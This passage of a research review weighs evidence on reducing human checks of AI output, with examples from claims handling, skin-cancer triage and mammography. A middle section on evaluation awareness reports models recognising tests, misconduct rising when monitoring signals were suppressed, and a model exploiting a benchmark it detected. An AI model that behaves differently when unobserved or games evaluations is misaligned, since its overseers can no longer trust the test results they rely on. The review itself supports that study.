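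*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has comparable figures from the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted work than for other work. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. The review rate was below 30% for contributors whom the paper classes as operating fleets of AI agents, but their rate was already low, at about 50%, in early 2024, before the agents were in use.

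Less review had no obvious effect on quality at the software company. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not become a larger share of all changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower damage, because reverts miss many defects and safer changes may be more likely to carry the AI label. The figures also do not show what would happen without reviewers, since people still reviewed two-thirds of the pull requests. Part of the decline in review was deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

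Reviewers often respond to high volume by using AI themselves. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. The results do not show that this solves the volume problem. Using AI also makes the review less independent, because a developer who relies on an AI summary of AI-written code may miss whatever the summary leaves out.

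Exception-only review reduces reviewers' workload only if it flags few items. TinyFish cites a study of 112 primary-care clinicians in which each additional alert during a consultation was associated with 30% lower odds that the clinician would accept an alert. At a hospital that changed its record system, interruptive drug alerts increased sixfold and acceptance of the most severe ones fell from 100% to 8.4%, though the new system may have changed the alerts in other ways too. Even so, a claims office that adds a rule after every complaint could end up with examiners who dismiss important flags.

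### Loss of skill after long reliance

A reviewer who works with AI for long enough may become worse at working without it. The main evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such software but still did some examinations without it. They compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

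The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the drop. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did far more colonoscopies after introducing the software, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even doctors using the software in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%. Since such software usually raises detection, the lower figure suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The 19 doctors were all highly experienced, so the study provides no evidence about trainees who have never worked without the software.

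Long use of AI may also teach people how to handle it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, clinicians new to AI left more patients untreated when the system withheld its prediction, but clinicians who had used AI before did not. The researchers did not assign experience at random, so the experienced clinicians may have differed in other ways.

If skill declines, an organisation may not find out while the AI is in use. The colonoscopy figures exist only because doctors still did some examinations unassisted. A claims office in which examiners always see a draft has no such figures and might discover the loss only when a rollback requires examiners to decide claims alone.

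### When the AI alone does better than the AI with a person

The strongest case for ending review comes from studies in which adding a person lowered quality. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 paper and found, as in their 2026 analysis, that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were largest in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when people were more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate.

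*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of a stronger AI, in which 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. They used either ordinary reference material alone or a language model as well. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it, so the physicians who could use it had access to better answers than their own but gained almost nothing from them.

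*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested how people's effect on AI output changes as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, some unaided and others with one of 13 language models. Experts graded the work from 0 to 7. On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. The weaker models alone scored between 3.3 and 3.7, and people using them averaged about 4.3. The best models alone averaged above 6, but people using them still averaged about 4.3. Merali concludes that participants improved weak output and made strong output worse.

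The bonus required a grade of 5, so participants did not simply stop once they had earned it. They worked with a chatbot and had to ask it for what they needed, rather than reviewing finished drafts, so some may never have seen an answer as good as the one the experts graded. Not every study found this ceiling. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the grades of assisted work by 0.18 standard deviations.

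An organisation deciding whether to end review needs a narrower comparison, between the same drafts before and after a reviewer has changed them, to learn how often reviewers spoil correct ones. If the AI alone beats people working with AI, that may only show that people failed to use it well. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* gives a clue from a study in which AI and people both extracted hospital quality measures from records. In nearly half the cases where they differed, the AI was right and the person was wrong. If half of the examiners' changes in the claims office were wrong, ending review would leave the number of errors unchanged.

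Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. A model that averages 6 out of 7 may still occasionally produce an answer that no professional would send, and a reviewer who makes most answers slightly worse might be the only person who stops it. None of these studies measured how often that happens. Their results also depend on who reviews. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists, and biased lists removed much of the gain. Evidence that junior staff add little to an AI's work is therefore a weak reason to remove senior reviewers.

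### Paid reviewers over months

Most experimental tasks are short. Schroeder and colleagues gave each person about 20 excerpts, and Merali's participants took about 26 minutes per task. They knew that researchers would assess their answers, and their mistakes harmed nobody. A claims examiner reads thousands of drafts over a year and has time to learn which kinds of claim the AI gets wrong, which should raise the catch rate. But the examiner may also get bored, work to a daily target and stop expecting errors, which should lower it. A session of an hour or two cannot show which effect is larger.

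Workplace records cover longer periods but rarely include a count of the errors that reviewers missed. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-written visit notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. Some of this variation reflects specialty, since ear, nose and throat specialists changed far more than family doctors did. Light editing, like a high agreement rate, can result from either good drafts or careless reading.

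*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used a second AI system to look for errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians chose to use, a 60% reduction from 0.69, so clinicians seem to pick the better drafts. These counts don't show what share of errors clinicians catch, because they include some false alarms and don't identify which errors clinicians corrected before sending the reply.

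He et al. have the longest record, with 28 months of paid work and 196,212 pull requests. They know who reviewed each pull request and whether the reviewer commented, but not how many defects the pull request contained, so they cannot calculate what share of the defects reviewers caught.

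## Experiments on AI systems when checking or correction stops

The AI's raw error rate in the claims office may not stay at 5% once review ends, even if nobody changes the system. Uncorrected mistakes may lead to further ones, or the AI may behave differently when there are signs that someone is testing or checking it. Researchers have studied both possibilities, though mostly on tasks unlike claims handling.

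### A ten-step task with and without correction

Suppose the AI handles a complicated claim in ten steps, such as reading the policy, dating the loss and pricing each item. It gets 98% of steps right when everything before them is correct. If an examiner corrects every error before the next step begins, the finished claim is always right. Without correction, the chance of a claim with no errors is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, if errors at different steps are independent.

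*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) expresses this reasoning as a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing a run without error falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. That chance falls to 50% after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, and after about 69 steps at 99%. The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, steps are independent and the model never corrects its own mistakes.

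Errors are rarely independent. Some claims are harder than others, so errors cluster, which makes the simple calculation too pessimistic. If the AI got all ten steps wrong on 2% of claims and made no mistakes on the rest, it would still get 98% of steps right, but 98% of claims would have no errors instead of 82%. But one error can also cause others, which makes the calculation too optimistic. Suppose that after a first uncorrected mistake, the AI's error rate on later steps rises to 30%.

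| Ten-step claims | Finished claims with no errors | Errors the AI makes per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner corrects every error at once | 100% | 20 |
| No correction, errors independent | 82% | 20 |
| No correction, 30% error rate after a first mistake | 82% | 44 |

The last two rows have the same share of flawless claims because the error rate rises only after something has gone wrong. But the AI now gets 4.4% of steps wrong instead of 2%.

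### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's own mistakes make it more error-prone. They gave each model a list of five-letter words paired with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

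Long conversations alone can lower accuracy. To separate that effect from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' previous answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number correctly, even to a wrong total. After an error-free history, which resembles full review that catches every mistake, many models were already less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

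Larger models were also affected. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but did worse after one with errors. The exception was a group of Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results over continuing a pattern, or because their earlier reasoning no longer appeared in the conversation. Many current systems also reason before answering, so self-conditioning may be weaker in them.

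Removing older turns from the conversation also reduced the problem. An office can get a similar effect by starting a new session for each claim. Telling the models to recheck their totals was less effective. It helped some models early on, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the conversation, and other models made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Adding up numbers is far simpler than most office work. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests. They judged that about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

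Later work finds that AI agents often fail to recover from a mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), AI judges assessed runs in which an agent had made at least one mistake. The agent never solved the task in 69.5% of these runs, and in 72.6% it kept acting without correcting the error. Faulty reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes, whereas faulty actions accounted for 24% and 45%. A reviewer who sees only the later actions may therefore correct those without correcting the misunderstanding that led to them.

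*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that looked ahead and compared whole sequences of steps recovered consistently. Asking a model to check its own work is a weaker substitute for an examiner. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve accuracy and can reduce it.

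### Errors that stay in the document

An AI starting a new session can't see earlier conversations, but a wrong date already in the file stays there. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how an agent can leave out a filter when it builds a table, then reuse the table as if it were correct. The final report may be wrong even though it is consistent.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this kind of damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They had 19 models make 20 edits in a row to real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, coding and music notation. The edits came in pairs, and the second should undo the first. For example, one instruction might split an accounting ledger into separate files by category, and the next would merge them again. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could score the result by how closely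 it matched the original. Every edit took place in a new session, and nobody corrected the documents between edits.

After 20 edits, the models had lost half of the content on average. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about a quarter. The table compares five models' final scores with the scores they would have had if every pair of edits had done the same proportional damage as the first pair.

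| Model | Score after 2 edits | Expected after 20 at a constant rate | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

All five did better than the constant-rate calculation predicts. One likely reason is that the averages combine easy and difficult fields. Most models could edit Python code almost without loss, while other documents deteriorated. Another is that a passage a model has already lost cannot be lost again. So the constant-rate formula is a poor forecast even where damage clearly accumulates.

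Results after two edits did not predict the final results. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level at that point but finished 16 points apart. An office that compares AI systems on single steps from clean files could easily choose the one that deteriorates faster.

Laban and colleagues did not have a person correct the document between edits, so they did not measure how much damage a reviewer would have prevented. Few office jobs involve undoing and redoing an edit ten times. In the claims office, the risk depends on how often the AI reads its own earlier output. If it misjudges a single claim for a stolen bicycle, the error probably won't affect later work. But an injury claim can stay open for two years, and each new letter may be based on the AI's previous summary.

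### How often models recognise a test

A system's raw error rate could also change because the system responds to signs that it is being assessed. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". It threatens the validity of any measurement taken under test conditions. A model might take more care in a test than in real use, or less because nothing in the test has real consequences.

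Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. In an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), nine models scored up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

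These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. The answers also depend partly on writing style. All the models rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than those written by other models.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared tests with real traffic at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of test as tests, but only 5.38% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". In many of its false alarms, people were trying out the model or asking for homework help.

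Models also sometimes mention tests without being asked. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety testing organization, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some scenarios. AI companies report similar findings in system cards, the documents they publish about testing new models. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model voiced awareness of being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. According to the company's card for Mythos 5, models do not always voice this awareness, so counting explicit mentions underestimates it.

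### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily work differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and found that how well a model detects tests and how much its behaviour changes can diverge substantially. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguish tests from real use, but a model can do so without acting on the distinction.

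To see how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers can suppress the internal activity associated with that recognition. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported modest increases in some kinds of misconduct, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, and limited effects on its other tests. This may mean that the model behaves somewhat worse when it does not suspect a test. But Anthropic suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case the same suspicion would also guard against misconduct in real use.

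Test awareness can also inflate a model's score for ordinary competence. Li and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that a task was an evaluation and exploited this, including one involving Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic later found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways and lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%, a correction that covers only those three answers.

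One way to avoid the problem is to test on real work. Williams and colleagues took the opening of real conversations and had a new model write the next reply. On all three measures of evaluation awareness, these replays scored within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. When the rate of some kind of misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the replays had predicted the direction 84% of the time. On the subset of categories where the researchers could compare methods, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The advantage may come more from using typical conversations than from hiding the test. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, and they underestimated one fault by a factor of 21.

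### Noticing a reviewer in office work

Recognising a test is different from noticing that a reviewer is present. Under full review, the drafts in the claims office are real work, so the AI may have no test to recognise. After the gate, it might notice that its instructions no longer mention an examiner, or that it now has a command to send letters instead of one to save drafts. If the office keeps the same instructions and tools, the AI may not be able to tell that anything has changed.

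According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's researchers separately altered the model's internal signals for tests and for monitoring. Altering the monitoring signal produced the most misconduct of the six conditions, though still less than two earlier Claude models showed without any intervention. The result suggests that sensitivity to monitoring can affect a model's behavior, but the researchers measured misconduct, not ordinary errors such as misreading a policy or getting a sum wrong.

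Very little of this evidence comes from office work. Williams and colleagues left business accounts out of their main study. Li and colleagues included GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, but the models disagreed about whether these were tests. One task asked for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the mention of grading as proof of a test, while GPT-5.4 classed the task as practical work because real work gets reviewed too. When asked about the motive behind the GDPval transcripts, GPT-5.4 almost always identified a practical purpose, but when asked where the same conversations came from, it usually identified a test.

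Neither team compared a model's error rates on the same office task with and without notice of a reviewer. The closest figure is from Williams and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 0.12% of ordinary conversations. If the claims office's AI did so in 0.12% of drafts, and all of those drafts contained an error once review ended, the raw error rate would rise from 5% to about 5.1%. The true effect could be larger, because the 0.12% counts only reasoning that the model wrote out, and instructions that mention an examiner on every claim might prompt such reasoning far more often.

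## Silent trials and estimates from fully reviewed cases

Before an organisation reduces review, it can estimate the effect of doing so from cases that both the AI and people have handled. It treats the AI's answer as the final decision and counts the errors that would have followed. Some of the most detailed examples concern DERM, the skin-cancer system described earlier, which began with a silent trial and can now discharge patients without a human check.

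### A silent trial of DERM

DERM analyses a close-up photograph of a mole or other skin lesion and gives a suspected diagnosis. From February 2020 to August 2021, researchers tested it at Chelsea and Westminster, an NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals) in London where dermatologists already assessed photographs remotely. Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*. Several of them work for Skin Analytics, which makes DERM. Staff took an extra smartphone picture of each lesion, and DERM analysed these pictures outside the clinic. The dermatologists did not see its answers, which therefore could not affect their judgement or the patients' care.

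The researchers set DERM to flag about 91% of cancers, because earlier studies suggested that dermatologists flag 91.46%. DERM then cleared 83.2% of the other lesions, and the dermatologists cleared 71.9%. But these dermatologists flagged a larger share of cancers than the earlier studies had suggested. They flagged 65 of the 67 (97.0%), while DERM flagged 61 (91.0%). With so few cancers, this gap could be due to chance, but comparing DERM with the published 91.46% would not have shown it.

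Because nobody had acted on DERM's results, the researchers could also rerun the same pictures with different settings. According to NICE, DERM flagged 94.0% of cancers and cleared 73.3% of other lesions with the more cautious settings that clinics were using by then. Both figures are close to the dermatologists', but this comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned it in advance.

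A silent trial still needs reference answers, and these depend partly on what people decided at the time. Only 240 of the 789 lesions had a biopsy result. For most of the others, the study used a consultant's diagnosis as the reference answer. If DERM flagged a cancer that the dermatologist cleared, the clinic probably did not take a biopsy, and the study would have counted DERM's correct answer as a false alarm.

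The trial also excluded lesions that DERM could not assess. These included seven skin cancers, three melanomas and four squamous cell carcinomas, for which the image was missing, the lesion was on a scar or the lesion was too large for the lens. NICE reports that about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM, so a clinic still needs people to assess them.

### The second read of lesions marked for discharge

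Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, describe DERM in routine use at two other trusts, in Birmingham and West Suffolk, between July 2021 and October 2022. If DERM suspected a cancer or a pre-cancerous lesion, a hospital dermatologist reviewed the case. If it classed all of a patient's lesions as benign, it marked the patient for discharge, and a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked the case within 48 hours. For this check, known as the second read, the dermatologist had the smartphone pictures and the patient's history, and could either confirm the discharge or send the case to a hospital dermatologist.

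The second readers overturned between 36% and 49% of the discharges, depending on the site and the version of DERM. Thomas and colleagues round this to 40–50%, and NICE quotes the rounded figure. The overturn rate is a poor guide to how many cancers DERM would miss on its own, although a rate this high would normally suggest a poor system. After the overturns, hospital dermatologists discharged 476 of the 1,317 patients and found cancer in only 12. An unsure second reader has good reason to overturn, because an unnecessary appointment does far less harm than a missed cancer.

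Two other studies found a similar pattern. *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, which the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned, covers four sites. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months of DERM at a trust in north-west England, from November 2024.

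| Where | Discharges DERM proposed | Overturned by second reader | Cancers found among those overturned | Cancers per 1,000 proposed discharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, older version | 1,561 | 583 (37%) | 12 | 8 |
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, newer version | 1,783 | 734 (41%) | 0 | 0 |
| Four sites in the commissioned evaluation | about 2,090 | 754 (36%) | 7 | 3 |
| North-west England | 311 | 80 (26%) | 4 | 13 |

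In Birmingham and West Suffolk, the second read led to about 110 extra hospital reviews for each cancer it found. In north-west England it led to 20, but that figure is based on only four cancers. Three of those four were basal cell carcinomas, which are usually low-risk, and the fourth was a squamous cell carcinoma. Most of the cancers in the commissioned evaluation were also basal cell carcinomas.

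These counts include only cancers that a second reader suspected. When DERM and the reviewer both judged a lesion harmless, the patient went home without a biopsy. Thomas and colleagues looked for patients who had returned with cancer after such a discharge and found none. But some patients may have gone elsewhere, and basal cell carcinomas grow slowly, so a patient might not return for years.

The zero for the newer version may also be too low. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary published under the same title, note that the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell when the trusts changed versions, from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. A new version of DERM cannot change how many patients have cancer, and a change in referrals is a less likely explanation because the share fell at both sites. Anderson and colleagues suspect that many patients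 were still waiting for a biopsy or its result, and that the study counted them as free of cancer. They also criticise the lack of detail about the 24.7% of cases that DERM did not assess.

Thomas and colleagues, several of whom worked for the manufacturer, concluded that their results justified removing the second read. Anderson and colleagues disagreed, and Earnshaw and colleagues thought removal might be premature. The counts show that the second read finds some cancers that DERM misses, but whether to remove it also depends on how many extra appointments a health service will accept to find one more cancer, most often a low-risk one.

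### Estimating what DERM would miss on its own

NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, a second read would raise this to about 98%. They based the increase on an evaluation in Leicestershire. On these figures, the second reader catches about three of the five cancers that DERM misses in every 100, so removing the second read would raise missed cancers from about two to five in every 100.

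The 95% is an assumption, and the improvement to 98% depends on another. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) assumed that dermatologists were right whenever they discharged a patient, as they explain in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, the published version of the assessors' report. If dermatologists miss some of the same cancers as DERM, both percentages are too high. Suppose both missed another five cancers for every 100 in the calculation. DERM then detects 95 of 105, or 90%, and the second read raises this to 93%. The reviewers find three of the ten cancers that DERM misses, a catch rate of only 30%.

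More recent figures come from the manufacturer. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues analysed lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. They included only lesions that had a second read, to avoid verification bias. This bias arises when a test's result determines who gets a definitive diagnosis. If a hospital biopsied only the patients DERM flagged, it would find cancer only in those patients, and DERM would appear to detect 100% of cancers however many it missed.

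Of 116,419 lesions, 77.5% had a final diagnosis. DERM detected 94.6% to 98.1% of serious lesions, depending on the type of lesion. Of the lesions it judged free of skin cancer, about 5 in 1,000 proved to be cancers, which is within the range found in the second-read studies. But a second read doesn't eliminate verification bias, only reduces it, because patients whom the reviewer also clears usually don't have a biopsy.

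The results depend heavily on how doctors reach the final diagnosis. DERM correctly cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy had shown to be benign. Doctors biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so the second group was harder for DERM too.

McLauchlan and colleagues included only lesions with a second read, so they also excluded any patients whom DERM had discharged alone. Some trusts, including Chelsea and Westminster, now let DERM discharge patients this way, but none of the studies above reports how many cancers it misses there. A hospital without a second read would learn of a missed cancer mainly when the patient returned, unless it still checked a random share of discharges and adjusted its figures to account for the unchecked ones.

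### NICE's decision and patients with darker skin

In May 2025, NICE issued guidance (HTE24) that lets the NHS use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. An earlier draft had recommended more research instead, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. NICE was concerned about missed or delayed diagnoses when DERM worked alone, but doubted whether using it with a second read would free any staff time. After objections to the recommendation, a review panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments.

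NICE now allows DERM to discharge patients without review but asks for regular monitoring of its accuracy. NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". That condition is much looser than requiring a maximum error rate or a minimum number of cases. Thomas and colleagues had suggested a stricter one, that DERM meet its target for detecting cancer for at least six months at two or more sites.

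Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that removing the second read would save a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a modest £60,000 or so and free the equivalent of 900 dermatologist appointments. These are the manufacturer's own figures, but the high overturn rates make a large saving in appointments plausible.

Patients with black or brown skin keep the second read for the full three years. NICE has no evidence that DERM does worse for them, but there is very little data on them. Fewer than 0.5% of skin cancers in the UK are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, 94 lesions on the two darkest of six skin types had a final diagnosis, and only one was an invasive cancer. DERM flagged it correctly, but one case is too few to support an estimate.

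For researchers to be 95% confident that DERM misses fewer than 5% of cancers in these patients, it would have to detect at least 59 cancers in a row. (If it missed exactly 5%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.) If one lesion in 94 is a cancer, researchers would need about 5,500 lesions to get 59 cancers. Keeping the second read in the meantime adds little work, since Skin Analytics says it affects only 2–4% of patients. The claims office could likewise reduce review of ordinary claims while examiners continue to check a rare type on which the AI has little track record.

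### Replaying archived cases

An organisation whose staff already judge every case twice can test an AI on old records. In breast screening in the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further review settles disagreements. Researchers estimate the effect of replacing the second radiologist by running the AI on archived images. If the AI agrees with the first radiologist, they treat that answer as final. If not, they use the decision the original readers reached.

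McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, estimated that this arrangement would cut the second reader's work by 88% while keeping accuracy non-inferior. An archive also provides years of follow-up, so researchers can count cancers that doctors found only after the screening. But the radiologists who read the archived images didn't know about the AI, so researchers cannot tell from a replay how they would have responded to it. Old images may also come from equipment or patients unlike today's.

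Walton and colleagues similarly took lesions with known diagnoses and calculated what would have happened if DERM's answers had determined who saw a specialist. About 52% of lesions would not have led to a referral. About 0.8% of all lesions would have been cancers that DERM wrongly kept from a specialist, mostly basal cell carcinomas.

The result depends on the referral rule. Walton and colleagues assumed that actinic keratoses, patches of sun damage that can become cancer, could be treated locally. Earnshaw and colleagues found three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, that DERM had labelled as actinic keratoses. The patients had seen a dermatologist because their hospital's rule was to refer such lesions. A replay can therefore underestimate harm if the organisation later adopts a looser referral rule than the one the researchers tested.

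### Three readers for every mammogram

In a paired study, people and the AI judge the same new cases. In ScreenTrustCAD, a paired study at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system read mammograms from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. They could see the AI's findings during that discussion but not when they first read the images. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) counted the cancers that each combination of readers had flagged.

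| Readers whose flags count | Cancers found | Compared with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 4% more |
| The AI alone | 246 | 2% fewer |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 8% more |

Every reader saw the same women, so a difference between rows cannot come from one group of patients being healthier than another. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and it missed 23 that at least one of them had flagged. All three combinations with the AI passed the study's non-inferiority test, which allowed them to detect up to 15% fewer cancers.

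But no woman in the study had her mammogram read by the AI alone. The researchers estimated that row by ignoring the radiologists' flags and counting the cancers in examinations the AI had flagged. They could not remove the radiologists from the recall decision in the same way. Each of the 246 cancers credited to the AI was counted only because radiologists agreed to recall the woman, and in many cases at least one of them had flagged the same examination. Without radiologists, a hospital would have to recall every woman the AI flagged or find another way to decide whom to recall.

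Radiologists may also have dismissed some correct AI flags in the recall discussions. In a later analysis, the same group reported that radiologists recalled about 5% of women flagged only by the AI, compared with about 14% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Among the women recalled, about 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with about 3% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The women whose AI flags were dismissed had no further tests at the time.

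Radiologists might also read differently if they knew no colleague would look at the same images. A trial has to reduce the number of readers for some women and not others to measure that, as the randomised Swedish trial MASAI did.

### Simulating what a safety driver prevented

Companies that test self-driving cars have a similar problem. A safety driver who takes over may prevent the collision that the company needs to count. Waymo therefore recreates the scene in a simulator. Its software continues driving from the moment the safety driver took over, and models of other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians respond to the car.

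*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers about 6.1 million miles of automated driving, nearly all of it with a safety driver. It reports 47 collisions and minor contacts, 18 on the road and 29 only in simulation. Counting only the events on the road would have left out about three in five. The simulated count is less certain because it depends on how other drivers' reactions are modeled. For example, a simulated driver may brake in time to avoid a crash when a distracted person would not.

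The claims office could apply the same method to each draft that examiners corrected. It could easily calculate how much money it would have overpaid or withheld, but it would have to guess whether a claimant would have appealed. The office may also never discover a wrong decision that an examiner misses, whereas in road testing a serious error that a safety driver misses often causes a collision that the company can count.

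### Effects that appear only after review ends

Silent trials and estimates from fully reviewed cases can measure the AI's raw error rate on current cases well if the reference answers are sound. But they use cases in which people were still reading, checking or ready to intervene, so they cannot show how people will behave when they no longer do this.

Photographers decide whether a lesion is suitable for DERM, and a second reader can catch their mistakes. The older version of DERM labelled two melanomas beneath the skin as benign, and a later investigation concluded that neither lesion should have entered the service. Like the clerks in the claims office, photographers might become more or less careful once nobody checks their decisions.

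Patients may react too. Lay members of NICE's committee worried that people would not trust a discharge by AI alone and would go back to their GP. Those visits would use up some of the time saved, though they could also reveal some missed cancers.

Counting missed cancers does not measure everything reviewers contribute. DERM recognises only a limited range of benign conditions, and clinical experts told NICE that dermatologists would typically identify others. Without a dermatologist's review, a patient with a painful but benign condition may wait longer for diagnosis and treatment.

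Without second readers, the manufacturer would also have fewer known failures to learn from when it develops the next version of DERM. When the company learns that DERM has missed a cancer, three dermatologists and an AI expert investigate the cause. Second readers find some of these missed cancers.

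## Trials in which human reading was actually reduced

Researchers in breast and cervical screening have gone beyond silent trials and replays by reducing how much people read and counting the disease found or missed.

### One radiologist instead of two

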